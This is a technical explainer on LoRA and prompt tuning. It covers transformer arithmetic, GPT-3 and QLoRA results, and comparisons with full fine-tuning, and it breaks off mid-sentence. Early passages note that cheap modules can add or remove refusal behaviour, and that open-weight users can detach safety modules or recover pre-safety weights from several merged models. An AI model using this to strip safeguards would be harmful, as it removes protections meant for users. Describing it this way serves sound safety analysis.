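# LoRA and prompt tuning: changing a frozen model's behaviour with small trained modules

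## Frozen models and small trained modules

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) and prompt tuning change how a large language model behaves by training a small add-on, called a module, while the model's weights stay frozen. The weights are the numbers the model learned in pretraining, the long and expensive first phase of training, and freezing them means that later training doesn't change them. The frozen network is called the base model. LoRA trains a pair of thin matrices whose product is added to an existing weight matrix. In prompt tuning, the module is a short sequence of vectors placed in front of the input.

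The base model and the active modules together determine a policy, meaning which outputs follow which inputs. Swapping modules changes the policy, so a company can run many policies from one stored copy of the base model. This matters for AI safety because developers train models to decline harmful requests, and a module that takes little compute to train can add or remove that behaviour. Whether anyone can then find, remove or reverse the change depends on how the module works and who has which files.

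### From text to the next token

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token from the ones before it. It produces an answer one token at a time by repeating this prediction. Modern models have billions to trillions of weights (Lambert, *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, 2026). Nearly all modern models are transformers, a design introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017).

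The model first turns each token into a vector by looking up its row in an embedding matrix, which has one row for each entry in a fixed vocabulary. Serret (2026), in *Understanding Transformers and Attention Mechanisms*, gives the vocabulary of Llama 3 70B as about 128,000 tokens and each row as 8,192 numbers long, so the embedding matrix alone has over a billion weights. Every later step works on vectors, and the arithmetic doesn't require them to be rows of the embedding matrix. Prompt tuning can therefore give the model trained vectors that don't correspond to any token in the vocabulary.

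The vectors then pass through a stack of alternating attention and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stack as a running sum, in which each layer multiplies the current vectors by its own matrices, uses the products to compute an update, and adds that update to the vectors.

Attention moves information between positions in the text. Three weight matrices, W_Q, W_K and W_V, multiply the vector at each position and give a query, a key and a value. Serret compares the arrangement to a database, where a query matches a key and brings back the value filed under it. In attention the match is a matter of degree. The model takes the dot product of one position's query with the key at every position available to it (when generating text, its own and all earlier ones) and divides by the square root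 of d_k, the number of entries in a key. A function called softmax then turns these scores into positive weights that sum to one. The output is the average of the values under those weights:

softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) V

Here Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all positions, one per row. A fourth matrix, W_O, maps the result back to the width of the running sum.

An MLP layer works on each position separately. In the 2017 design, one matrix expands the vector from 512 entries to 2,048, a function sets the negative entries to zero, and another matrix shrinks the vector back to 512. After the last layer, a matrix converts the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns those scores into probabilities.

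A layer pair of this design has six main weight matrices, four for attention and two for the MLP. LoRA modules attach to matrices like these.

### What training changes

Training runs the model on an example and computes a loss, a single number that is high when the output is bad. It then computes the gradient, which describes how a small change to each weight would affect the loss, and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Freezing a weight means leaving it out of this adjustment.

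Freezing most of a model's weights saves a lot of memory during training. Adam, the usual training algorithm, stores a gradient and two running averages for each trained weight. *Scaling Down to Scale Up* (Lialin, Deshpande and colleagues, 2023) puts the total memory needed for training at 12 to 20 times what the weights alone occupy. For the seven-billion-weight model LLaMA2-7B, *A Survey on LoRA of Large Language Models* (Mao, Ge and colleagues, 2024) reports that full fine-tuning, which may change every weight, takes about 60 GB, while LoRA takes about 23 GB, little enough for a good gaming card instead of a data-centre machine.

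Pretraining consists mostly of predicting the next token in huge amounts of text. What follows is post-training, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes as a many-stage process with three optimization methods:

- **Supervised fine-tuning** trains the model to reproduce example answers.
- **Preference training** uses comparisons between answers and makes the preferred kind more likely. Some versions first train a separate model to act as judge, while direct preference optimization (DPO) learns from the pairs themselves.
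- **Reinforcement learning** has the model produce its own answers, scores them and reinforces those that score well. In the newest variant the judge is a program, for example a unit test or an exact-match check, as *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains.

Recent open models are trained with all of these methods in turn. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) lists the sequence for OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 as supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning in which a program scores the outputs. Any of these methods can update a whole model or only a module.

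### Rank and singular vectors

A matrix turns an input vector into an output vector, and its rank is the number of independent directions in which the output can vary. For example, the matrix W with rows (3, 0) and (0, 1) sends the input (x, y) to (3x, y). Its outputs can point anywhere in the plane, so its rank is two.

The matrix M with rows (2, 4) and (1, 2) sends (x, y) to (2x + 4y, x + 2y), which is x + 2y times the vector (2, 1). Every output lies on one line, so M has rank one. M is also the product of the column (2, 1) and the row (1, 2), so these two vectors determine all four of its entries.

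Singular vectors describe the same thing in terms of direction and strength. Any matrix sends some set of perpendicular input directions to perpendicular output directions, scaling each by some factor. The directions are the singular vectors and the factors are the singular values. For W, the directions are the two axes, with values 3 and 1. M sends (1, 2) to (10, 5), which is five times as long and points along (2, 1), and sends (2, −1) to zero, so its singular values are 5 and 0. The rank of a matrix is the number of its singular values that are not zero.

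Storing a two-by-two matrix as a product of two vectors saves no space, but factoring a low-rank change to a matrix in a real model saves most of the storage. Mao and colleagues give the example of an MLP matrix in LLaMA2-7B with 11,008 × 4,096 = 45,088,768 entries. A rank-four change to this matrix, stored as two thin matrices, needs 60,416 numbers, about 0.13% as many.

Adding M to W gives a rank-two matrix with rows (5, 4) and (1, 3). Its four numbers don't show which part came from W and which from M, so they aren't enough on their own to undo the merge.

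### A new model for every task

Full fine-tuning starts from a copy of the pretrained weights and may change all of them, so it produces another complete model for each task. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) calculated the storage needed for GPT-3, whose 175 billion weights take up 350 GB. A hundred fine-tuned versions need about 35 TB, whereas one base model with a hundred LoRA modules needs about 354 GB.

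In *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning for NLP*, Houlsby, Giurgiu and colleagues (2019) froze the language model BERT and inserted small new layers, called adapters, at two places in each transformer layer. An adapter reduces its input vector to a few entries, applies a nonlinear function, expands the result to the original size and adds it to the input. Its weights start near zero, so the network initially behaves almost exactly as it did before. On GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, the adapted model averaged 80.0, compared with 80.4 for full fine-tuning, and each task added new weights equal to 3.6% of the model. Covering all the GLUE tasks took 1.3 times the original number of weights with adapters and nine times with full fine-tuning. Training on a new task also could not worsen performance on old ones, because the shared weights stayed fixed.

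The cost appears when the model runs. Adapter layers add steps that the hardware must carry out one after another, and Hu and colleagues measured the delay on a medium-sized GPT-2. With large batches it was 2 to 3%. With a single short input, which is closer to how a live service works, it was 21 to 30%. (Many writers now call LoRA modules "adapters" as well, although a LoRA module adds no layer.)

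In *Prefix-Tuning*, Li and Liang (2021) trained a prefix, a set of vectors that occupies extra positions before the content at every layer, without changing the network's structure. Later positions attend to these vectors as if they belonged to real tokens. A prefix equal to 0.1% of the model's weights roughly matched full fine-tuning at turning data tables into sentences. On news summaries, it scored 35.05 on ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap with human-written summaries, against 37.25 for full fine-tuning, and a prefix twenty times larger closed only part of the gap. Li and Liang also noted that each user could have a private prefix, and that one batch could mix requests from different users. Hu and colleagues objected that a prefix takes up room in the input that the task could use. They also found prefixes hard to train, with results that did not improve steadily as the prefix grew.

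### Low intrinsic dimension

One line of evidence for why so few numbers can be enough came from a technique in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2018). The technique treats all of a model's weights as one point in a space with millions of dimensions. It restricts training to a random d-dimensional slice through that point, so training adjusts only d numbers. It then repeats training with larger d until the model reaches 90% of the score that unrestricted training gives. That value of d estimates the task's intrinsic dimension.

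Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, applied this to pretrained language models. RoBERTa-Large, which has 355 million weights, needed 207 trained numbers to learn whether two sentences paraphrase each other, and 774 for a similar task with questions. The smaller BERT-Base needed 1,608 and 8,030 for the same tasks. When they pretrained a model from scratch, the intrinsic dimension of later tasks kept falling as pretraining continued, even though pretraining didn't include those tasks. The finding that larger models need fewer numbers is less certain, because it compares existing models that differ in how they were trained as well as in size. The 90% threshold is also lenient. If full training reaches 85% accuracy, 76.5% counts as success.

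LoRA assumes more than these results strictly imply. Training in a random 200-dimensional subspace still changes every weight, and the change to any one matrix can have full rank. Hu and colleagues hypothesized that the change to each weight matrix also has a low "intrinsic rank", and they designed LoRA to allow only a low-rank change, the product BA of two thin matrices.

### Four ways to undo a change

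Who can reverse a change to a model depends first on where the weights are. A provider that offers a model through an API (an interface over the internet) keeps the weights on its own machines, and customers send and receive text. A developer that releases open weights publishes the files, so anyone who downloads them can run, inspect and edit the model, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

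**Detaching** a module means running the base model without it. This restores the original model exactly, because training never changed the base weights, but it works only if nobody has merged the module into them. An API provider can detach a module from one request to the next, but its customers can do so only if the provider gives them the option. With open weights, anyone can leave out a module that comes as a separate file. This makes it easy to remove a harmful module, but also one that made the model safe.

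**Subtracting** reverses a merge, in which BA was added to the stored matrix. Anyone who has both the merged weights and the module can subtract BA and recover the original weights up to rounding error. In the small example above, subtracting M from the matrix with rows (5, 4) and (1, 3) gives W. Hu and colleagues proposed this as a quick way to switch tasks. A provider can always do it if it kept its module files, but a downloader can do it only if the developer also published the module.

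Someone who has merged weights but no separate module can only try to infer the original weights. A single merged matrix is not enough, because it can be split into a low-rank part and a remainder in infinitely many ways. Several models fine-tuned from the same base narrow the possibilities. *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models* (Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen, 2024) showed that someone with several such merged LoRA models can recover the base weights. The original developer doesn't need this method, and an API customer can't use it without access to the weights. It matters to developers who publish only the safety-trained versions of a model and assume that the version before safety training stays private.

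**Training against** the change means training the model further towards its old behaviour. This takes suitable data and the ability to train the model, but not the module or the original weights, so the provider can do it and so can anyone with open weights. An API customer can do it only if the provider sells fine-tuning as a service, in which case the provider can screen the data and test the result. Training produces new weights that behave like the originals in the cases the trainer checked, but it doesn't restore the originals. After full fine-tuning, if no copy of the original weights survives, this may be the only way to recover the old behaviour.

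## How LoRA changes a weight matrix

In 2021 Hu and colleagues tested LoRA on GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights in 96 layers. They used LoRA to adapt the model to three tasks: turning questions about a table into database queries, judging whether one sentence follows from another, and summarizing chat conversations.

### One matrix and its module

Take a single weight matrix W₀ with d rows and k columns. It turns an input vector x of k numbers into an output h = W₀x of d numbers. Full fine-tuning replaces W₀ with W₀ + ΔW, where ΔW can be any d × k matrix. LoRA allows only a ΔW equal to a d × r matrix B times an r × k matrix A, scaled by a fixed number α/r. The output becomes

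h = (W₀ + (α/r)BA)x = W₀x + (α/r)BAx

The rank r is much smaller than d and k. The matrix A reduces x to r numbers, B expands them into a vector of length d, and the module adds the scaled result to the frozen weight matrix's output. Each row of A measures how far the input points in one direction, and the matching column of B is the direction in which the module shifts the output. A rank-four module has four such row-column pairs.

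In a toy case, W₀ is the 2 × 2 identity matrix, which returns its input unchanged. α and r are both 1, A = (0, 1) and B = (2, 0)ᵀ, where ᵀ turns a row into a column. For x = (1, 1), W₀x is (1, 1) and Ax is 0 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 1. Multiplying B by 1 gives (2, 0), and adding this to W₀x makes h (3, 1) instead of (1, 1). For x = (1, 0), Ax is zero, so the module has no effect.

### The first training step

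Hu and colleagues filled A with random numbers from a Gaussian distribution and B with zeros. BA is then zero, so training starts exactly at the base model. Only A and B receive gradients that change them. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the output h, the chain rule gives

gradient for B = (α/r) g(Ax)ᵀ

gradient for A = (α/r) Bᵀg xᵀ

B starts at zero, so the gradient for A is also zero at first. The gradient for B depends on Ax, which is nonzero because A is initialized randomly. The first training step therefore changes only B, and A starts to change at the second step.

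One such step can produce the toy module. Suppose A starts as (0, 1) and B as (0, 0)ᵀ, and the right output for x = (1, 1) is (3, 1). If the loss is half the squared distance from that target, g is (1, 1) − (3, 1) = (−2, 0). Since Ax = 1, the gradient for B is (−2, 0)ᵀ. Plain gradient descent with a learning rate (step size) of 1 subtracts this from B, giving (2, 0)ᵀ. If A had also started at zero, both gradients would be zero and neither matrix would ever change.

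Starting with a random B and a zero A would also avoid that problem. Hayou, Ghosh and Yu (2024) compared the two options in *The Impact of Initialization on LoRA Finetuning Dynamics* and found that a random A with a zero B did better on average. They attribute this to the larger learning rates it tolerates before the output becomes unstable. *Beyond Zero Initialization* (2025) also favours the random A for training with Adam.

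Most of the learning seems to happen in the matrix that starts at zero. *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* (Chen, Villar and Hayou, 2026) shows that when A starts random and B starts at zero, changes to A matter less and less as the model's width and the module's rank grow, so A acts almost like a fixed random projection while B learns. The analysis assumes one trainable layer, one training example and a simplified Adam, but the best learning rates in experiments on real models followed the pattern it predicts. When B starts random and A starts at zero, with no scaling by rank, the best learning rate for LoRA roughly matched the best one for full fine-tuning, so a developer can search for it with LoRA first, which takes less compute.

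### The scaling factor

Hu and colleagues set α to the first rank they tried and kept it fixed. They divided by r so that changing the rank would not require a new search for the learning rate. Chen and colleagues found that, with a factor of 1/r, the best learning rate for a small Llama model stayed about the same across ranks, although a slightly higher rate made training diverge.

Whether α matters in its own right is disputed. Hu and colleagues considered tuning α roughly equivalent to tuning the learning rate under Adam. Common practice, as *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) describes it, is to fix α at 32 or 64, or to set it to r or 2r. *The Hidden Power of Scaling Factor in LoRA Optimization* (2026) argues that these values are far too small. A training step changes A by ΔA and B by ΔB, so the product BA changes by

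BΔA + ΔBA + ΔBΔA

The terms BΔA and ΔBA move the weight matrix in a direction that lowers the loss. The third term, ΔBΔA, arises because both matrices change at once, and it is not guaranteed to lower the loss. Doubling α doubles all three terms, whereas doubling the learning rate doubles the first two and quadruples the third.

The experiments fit this account. On Llama 3 with one billion weights, raising α from 16 while keeping the low learning rate of full fine-tuning gave a lower loss than raising the learning rate. Across two model sizes and two datasets, the best α was at least 256 and grew roughly with the square root of r.

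### The size of the GPT-3 module

Each query or value matrix in GPT-3 has 12,288 rows and 12,288 columns, or about 151 million entries. In most experiments Hu and colleagues gave these two matrices in each of the 96 layers a module and froze everything else, including the MLP layers. At rank four, the number of trained values is

2 × 96 × 4 × (12,288 + 12,288) = 18,874,368

That is about 0.01% of the model. At two bytes per number, the module is about 38 MB, close to the 35 MB that Hu and colleagues report from a rounded count of 18 million. The full model is 350 GB, about 10,000 times as much, so even a hundred modules add little storage.

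Training memory fell by a smaller factor, from 1.2 TB to 350 GB. The frozen weights must stay in memory because the model uses them for every prediction and the training signal passes back through them to reach modules in earlier layers. Training also sped up from 32.5 to 43.1 tokens per second on each GPU, which cut training time by about a quarter.

### Merging

(α/r)BA has the same shape as W₀, so after training a developer can add the two once and store the sum. In the toy case, the merged matrix has rows (1, 2) and (0, 1), and multiplying it by (1, 1) gives (3, 1) again. The merged model does exactly as many multiplications as the base model, so the module adds no time at inference, when the model runs.

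Unlike LoRA's matrices, adapter layers can't be merged into an existing weight matrix, because there is a nonlinear function between their two matrices. They therefore slow the model down, by up to 30% on GPT-2, while a merged LoRA model runs as fast as a fully fine-tuned one.

A merged matrix contains only one module, so the model can't serve requests for different modules in the same batch. A developer who needs to do that can leave the modules unmerged and compute BAx alongside W₀x, which adds a little work. A developer who keeps a copy of a merged module can still undo the merge later by subtracting it.

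### Results on GPT-3

The table gives the best validation scores that Hu and colleagues report for each method. WikiSQL is the database task and MNLI is the sentence task, both scored by accuracy in percent. SAMSum is the summarizing task, scored by ROUGE-L.

| Method | Trained numbers | WikiSQL | MNLI | SAMSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 175 billion | 73.8 | 89.5 | 44.5 |
| LoRA, small | 4.7 million | 73.4 | 91.7 | 45.9 |
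| LoRA, larger | 37.7 million | 74.0 | 91.6 | 45.1 |
| Adapter layers | 40.1 million | 73.2 | 91.5 | 45.1 |
| Bias terms only | 14.2 million | 71.3 | 91.0 | 43.5 |
| Prefix-tuning | 20.2 million | 70.1 | 89.5 | 43.5 |
| Trained input vectors | 3.2 million | 63.1 | 88.6 | 40.5 |

WikiSQL scores vary by about half a point between runs, so LoRA and full fine-tuning are tied on that task. LoRA's two-point lead on MNLI is well outside the noise, but it may be due more to a weak baseline than to LoRA. Training only the bias terms, the constants that layers add after a multiplication, also beat full fine-tuning on MNLI, by 1.5 points. Full fine-tuning can change those constants and all the other weights, so it was probably not at its best. Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues (2023) later found in *QLoRA*, a paper on a memory-saving variant of LoRA, that the default settings for full fine-tuning of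 another model were poorly tuned. It is safest to conclude that LoRA matched full fine-tuning on these three tasks. Mao and colleagues describe a remaining gap on others, such as mathematical reasoning.

LoRA also did well with little data. After training on 100 MNLI examples, it reached 63.8% accuracy, compared with 60.2% for full fine-tuning and 37.6% for trained input vectors. Guessing gives 33.3%. With 1,000 or 10,000 examples, LoRA and full fine-tuning were within 0.3 percentage points of each other.

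Combining LoRA with trained input vectors, which prompt tuning also uses, produced the best WikiSQL score. Adding twelve of these vectors to a rank-64 LoRA module raised the score from 73.6 to 76.2. On MNLI, adding them made no difference.

### How low the rank can go

Most surprisingly, the rank mattered little. With modules on all four attention matrices, rank one scored 74.1 on WikiSQL and rank 64 scored 73.9, despite having 64 times as many trained numbers. The choice of matrices mattered more. With about 18 million trained numbers in each case, rank eight on the query matrices alone scored 70.4, while rank four on queries and values and rank two on all four matrices both scored 73.7.

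To see why rank one was enough, Hu and colleagues compared the directions that rank-8 and rank-64 modules learned from the same base model. Only the strongest direction overlapped substantially between the two, which suggests that much of what the other directions held was noise.

Hu and colleagues also asked whether a module adds something new or strengthens something already there. They took a query matrix from the middle of GPT-3 and measured how strongly it acts along the directions of a rank-four module. Its strength along those directions was only 0.32, compared with 61.95 for the whole matrix, but this was well above the 0.02 for random directions. The module's own strength was 6.91, more than twenty times the base matrix's strength along the same directions. They concluded that LoRA may amplify features that pretraining had learned but not emphasized.

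The results at rank one may not generalize. Hu and colleagues expected a small rank to fail on some tasks, such as one in a different language from the pretraining text. On GPT-2, the validation loss kept improving until rank 16. The scaling factor may also have hidden the benefit of higher ranks, because with α fixed, dividing by r makes the factor 16 times smaller at rank 64 than at rank 4. *A Rank Stabilization Scaling Factor for Fine-Tuning with LoRA* (2023) argues that this may have led Hu and colleagues to conclude wrongly that very low ranks suffice. It proposes dividing by the square root of r instead.

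Later work also moved away from training only the attention matrices. Dettmers and colleagues matched full fine-tuning of the seven-billion-weight LLaMA when they put modules on every weight matrix in the transformer layers, but not when they put them only on queries and values. The rank again made no difference. The *LoRA primer* in the documentation of Thinking Machines, an AI company, also reports that attention-only LoRA does worse, even with the same number of trained values. However, version 0.20 of PEFT, a widely used software library for LoRA, still targets queries and values by default, according to Hugging Face's documentation.

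### QLoRA

Because LoRA removes most of the optimizer's memory, the frozen weights become the largest use of memory in training. QLoRA shrinks them by quantizing them, which means storing each weight with fewer bits. Dettmers and colleagues used four bits instead of sixteen, which leaves only 16 possible values. They spaced those values to suit the bell-shaped distribution of pretrained weights, and each block of 64 weights shares a scale that adjusts the values to the block's range.

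Storing the frozen weights in four bits doesn't change the LoRA equation. When the model needs a matrix, the software converts its four-bit weights back to 16-bit numbers, multiplies the input by them and adds the output of a 16-bit LoRA module. Gradients pass through the converted weights but change only A and B. For a model with 65 billion weights, this cut training memory from more than 780 GB to less than 48 GB, which fits on a single data-centre GPU.

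The lost precision had little effect on the scores. Dettmers and colleagues trained LLaMA models with 7 to 65 billion weights on two datasets and tested them on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. QLoRA averaged 53.1% and 16-bit LoRA 53.0%. The researchers compared QLoRA directly with full fine-tuning only on models of up to three billion weights, so the evidence that QLoRA matches full fine-tuning at larger sizes depends on 16-bit LoRA matching it too.

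LoRA training on four-bit weights now works on much larger models. The research organization LMSYS (2026) used it for reinforcement learning on Kimi K3, an open model with 2.8 trillion weights, sixteen times as many as GPT-3. In a twelve-hour run, the model's score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 43.3% to 76.7%.

Merging is harder with a quantized base. QLoRA keeps the module separate from the four-bit weights, as *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks* (2026) points out. Adding BA to those weights gives numbers that generally fall between the 16 values that four bits can represent, and rounding them back can erase the change. For example, if neighbouring values are 0.1 apart and the module adds 0.02 to a weight at one of them, rounding returns the old weight.

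*Scale-QLoRA* (2026) tested several models and tasks and found that merging and rounding lowered accuracy in every combination but one. Some merged models scored the same as the base model before fine-tuning. A developer can keep the merged weights in 16 bits, but then loses the memory saving. Scale-QLoRA instead trains only the scales that blocks of weights share and leaves the four-bit values unchanged, which makes the merge exact.

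## How LoRA differs from full fine-tuning

On the three tasks Hu and colleagues chose, LoRA and full fine-tuning reached about the same scores. Researchers still disagree about how equivalent the two methods are. Task scores don't show whether LoRA can fit a much larger dataset, or whether two models that do equally well on the new task have retained the same amount of their earlier knowledge.

*LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024) compared the two methods on code and mathematics and presented LoRA as a trade-off, in which the model learns less of the new task but forgets less of what it already knew. It measured forgetting by the score on unrelated tests of common sense and school science, where a lower score means more forgetting. After training on programming instructions, a fully fine-tuned model scored 0.414 and a rank-64 LoRA model scored 0.509. After training on 20 billion tokens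 of raw code, full fine-tuning scored 0.545 and LoRA at rank 256 scored 0.617. After training on mathematics, the scores were nearly equal, at 0.613 for full fine-tuning and 0.616 for LoRA at rank 256. Later experiments have challenged both the claim that LoRA learns less and the claim that it forgets less.

### When LoRA learns as much

*LoRA Without Regret* (John Schulman and Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) is the main challenge to the claim that LoRA learns less than full fine-tuning. The lab trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with LoRA at ranks from 1 to 512 and with full fine-tuning. It tried a range of learning rates for each condition and kept the best, so that a poorly chosen rate would not put either method at a disadvantage. The supervised datasets were Tulu 3, which covers instruction following, and OpenThoughts3, which contains worked reasoning. The lab compared losses instead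 of scores on generated answers because losses are less noisy.

High-rank LoRA and full fine-tuning followed nearly the same curve, with the loss falling linearly with the logarithm of the number of steps. Lower ranks followed this curve at first but then fell behind, and the lower the rank, the earlier this happened. Thinking Machines Lab interprets this as the module running out of capacity. The loss keeps falling after that point, but each step reduces it by less than in full fine-tuning.

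The amount of data a module can hold is only roughly known. Earlier research on synthetic facts found that neural networks store about two bits per weight. Ordinary text has a loss of around one bit per token, so memorizing a dataset should take at most about one bit per token, and learning a general skill takes less. As a very rough rule, Thinking Machines advises training at least as many weights as there are tokens in the example answers. A rank-256 module on every matrix of Llama 3.1 8B has about 700 million weights. At rank 32, the default in the company's training service, it has about 88 million, enough by this rule for 88 million tokens of answers. That covers many post-training datasets but nothing on the scale of pretraining, where *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* found that LoRA did worse than full fine-tuning.

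Matching full fine-tuning also depended on where the modules were placed and how training was run. Attention-only LoRA did worse even at high rank. On Llama 3.1 8B, a rank-256 module on the attention matrices, with 250 million trained parameters, did worse than a rank-128 module on the MLP matrices, with 240 million. Adding attention modules to the MLP modules didn't improve results further. A possible reason is that early training depends on the gradients of all the weights together, and most of the weights are in the MLP layers, so a module that leaves those layers out can't imitate the first steps of full fine-tuning.

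On 10,000 reasoning examples, LoRA also fell further behind full fine-tuning as the batch size (the number of examples the model processes before each update) grew. A higher rank didn't close the gap. Thinking Machines Lab suspects this is because the product BA is harder to optimize than a single free matrix. The difference may matter little in practice, since both methods reached their best loss with small batches.

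The best learning rate for LoRA was about ten times that for full fine-tuning. The factor was 9.8 in a fit across 14 Llama and Qwen models, and seemed closer to 15 for runs of under about 100 steps. Nobody has a good explanation for it. A simple derivation gives a factor of the model's width divided by 2α, which is 64 for a width of 4,096 and an α of 32. The factor matters when reading older comparisons, because developers who reuse the learning rate from full fine-tuning often conclude that LoRA works poorly.

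Under the right conditions, LoRA reaches the same loss as full fine-tuning with less arithmetic. For an N × N matrix, full fine-tuning needs N² multiplications to compute the output, N² to pass the gradient back to earlier layers and N² to compute the gradient of the matrix itself. LoRA skips the last step and adds 6Nr multiplications for its two thin matrices. Its total is therefore 2N² + 6Nr instead of 3N², which is slightly more than two thirds as many when r is small.

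### How little reinforcement learning has to store

Thinking Machines Lab found that rank-one LoRA matched full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning. Llama 3.1 8B reached the same peak accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems with either method. With Qwen3 8B on DeepMath, a larger and harder set, the learning curves for different ranks and for full fine-tuning were almost identical. Both methods also produced longer reasoning in which the model checked its work and backtracked.

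The lab had expected this because of how little information the training signal carries. The policy-gradient methods it used give each complete answer a single mark, right or wrong. The update is

G = S × Adv

where S is the gradient of the log-probability of that answer and Adv, the advantage, is how much better the answer scored than the model's other attempts at the same problem. S depends on the model and the answer but not on the marking scheme. Whatever the update reveals about which answers earn a reward must therefore come through the single number Adv. In the language of information theory,

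I(G; R | history) ≤ H(Adv)

The left side is the information that G carries about the reward function R, given everything earlier in training. The right side is the entropy of the advantage, the average number of bits needed to record it. If answers are only marked right or wrong, the entropy is at most one bit per answer. Supervised training can supply about one bit per token, or roughly a thousand times as much when answers are thousands of tokens long.

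In one experiment, the model wrote 32 answers to each of about 10,000 problems. If each answer provides at most one bit of information for training, the total is at most 320,000 bits. A rank-one module for Llama 3.1 8B has about three million trained numbers, nearly ten times as many, and could hold about six million bits at two bits per number. The same calculation suggests that a small module could reproduce DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model that learned from 5.3 million answers.

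A model receives at most one bit per answer. If it gets one answer in a hundred right, it receives only about 0.08 bits per answer, and if it never succeeds, it receives none. The bound also applies only to this family of algorithms, since other kinds of reinforcement learning could extract more from each attempt. Most importantly, the count shows that a small module has enough capacity to store what is learned, but not that training will find the right parameter values.

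Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide to reproducing the experiments, supports the result with another model. SmolLM3, which has three billion weights, was trained on mathematics problems for 500 steps and reached the same average reward with a rank-one module as with full fine-tuning.

Both low and high ranks have failed in other training setups. In *Plasticity vs. Rigidity*, Khan, Tafveez and Bhatti trained models of up to 1.5 billion weights on one GPU for less than a day. Modules of rank eight consistently failed to learn the reasoning tasks, while high-rank modules succeeded. In *Structure Over Scale*, Kazakov and Javat (2026) used Qwen3 8B and the hardest DeepMath problems. Accuracy was between 76% and 79% for ranks from 1 to 32, 73.1% at rank 64 and 4.7% at rank 128.

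The collapse at high rank must have come from how training proceeded, since too little capacity can't explain it. Kazakov and Javat kept α at 32. They let the learning rate rise and then decay, because every method collapsed in their setup at the constant rate that Thinking Machines Lab used. Larger batches didn't prevent the collapse at high ranks and even made rank 64 collapse, but they also meant fewer updates in a single pass over the data, so this test doesn't isolate the effect of batch size. The modules that failed had concentrated most of their change in a few directions, far fewer than their rank allowed. A rank-one module can therefore be enough for reinforcement learning, but whether LoRA matches full fine-tuning depends on the whole training setup.

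A variant that outperforms plain LoRA is weak evidence that LoRA needs repair unless plain LoRA was tuned just as carefully. *LoFT* (Tastan, Laskaridis and colleagues, 2026) reports that LoRA can still trail full fine-tuning in accuracy and often learns more slowly. It traces the gap to Adam's running averages, which in LoRA are computed for A and B instead of the full matrix, and narrows the gap by correcting those averages. But *Learning Rate Matters* found that plain LoRA and several variants reached peak performance within 1 to 2% of each other when each used its own best learning rate.

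### New directions in the weights

Even if LoRA and full fine-tuning learn a task equally well, they may change the model in different ways. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) compared the singular vectors of weight matrices before and after training. They used cosine similarity, which is the dot product for vectors of length one. It is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular.

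After full fine-tuning, the strongest singular vectors lined up almost one to one with the old ones and had similar singular values. After LoRA, some of the strongest resembled none of the old ones. Shuttleworth and colleagues named these intruder dimensions. Formally, a singular vector y of the tuned matrix is an intruder if

max_i cos(y, x_i) < ε

where the x_i are the singular vectors of the pretrained matrix and ε is a chosen threshold, for example 0.5.

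A singular vector can be unlike every old direction even though the old directions together span the whole space. For example, let W be a 16 × 16 diagonal matrix with values evenly spaced from 0.9 to 1.0, so that its singular vectors are the coordinate axes. Let v be the vector whose entries are all 1/4, an equal mix of those axes. Its length is one, because 16 × (1/4)² = 1, and its cosine with each axis is 0.25. Now add the rank-one update 2vvᵀ. W already stretches v by about 0.95 and the update adds 2, so the largest singular value of the sum is about 2.95. Its singular vector is almost exactly v, which makes it an intruder for any ε noticeably above 0.25.

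In n dimensions, the largest cosine can be as low as 1/√n. In two dimensions this minimum is 0.71, so no vector can count as an intruder at ε = 0.5. In a matrix 4,096 wide, the minimum is about 0.016.

Shuttleworth and colleagues looked for intruders among the ten strongest singular vectors of each matrix. They studied RoBERTa-base, a small language model, on six classification tasks, and LLaMA models with seven billion weights tuned for chat, code and mathematics. LoRA produced intruders on LLaMA2-7B at ranks as high as 256, while full fine-tuning almost never did, even with ε between 0.6 and 0.9. A mathematics model trained with LoRA at rank 2,048 had none, so the effect fades as LoRA approaches an unrestricted update. *VeFA* (2025) also found intruders after LoRA training on a larger RoBERTa model and showed that their number and strength vary separately from layer to layer.

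Intruder dimensions seem to arise partly because LoRA multiplies two trained matrices. If A and B each amplify one direction four times as much as another, their product can amplify it sixteen times as much. When Shuttleworth and colleagues froze a random A with equal singular values and trained only B, strong intruders became much rarer. Higher learning rates produced more intruders, and so did keeping α at 8 instead of raising it with the rank.

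### Intruders and forgetting

To find out whether intruders do harm, Shuttleworth and colleagues measured how well RoBERTa still predicted text like its pretraining data. On MNLI, the sentence task that Hu and colleagues had used, LoRA at every rank and full fine-tuning all reached between 86.7% and 87.5% accuracy. LoRA still forgot less than full fine-tuning, which strengthens the earlier view because it shows that LoRA didn't forget less simply because it had learned less.

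LoRA lost this advantage at the highest learning rates, where it forgot more than full fine-tuning. Rank-eight models trained at different rates reached similar accuracy on MNLI, but those trained at higher rates had more intruders and predicted the old text worse. The rank correlation between the number of intruders and forgetting was 0.97, and on LLaMA2-7B it was a weaker but still statistically significant 0.59. The number of intruders had no significant relation to task accuracy in either model.

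A correlation could arise because high learning rates cause intruders and forgetting separately. The researchers therefore changed the intruders directly, without further training. In each matrix they took the strongest intruder, with singular value σ and singular vectors u and v, and shrank its contribution to a fraction λ:

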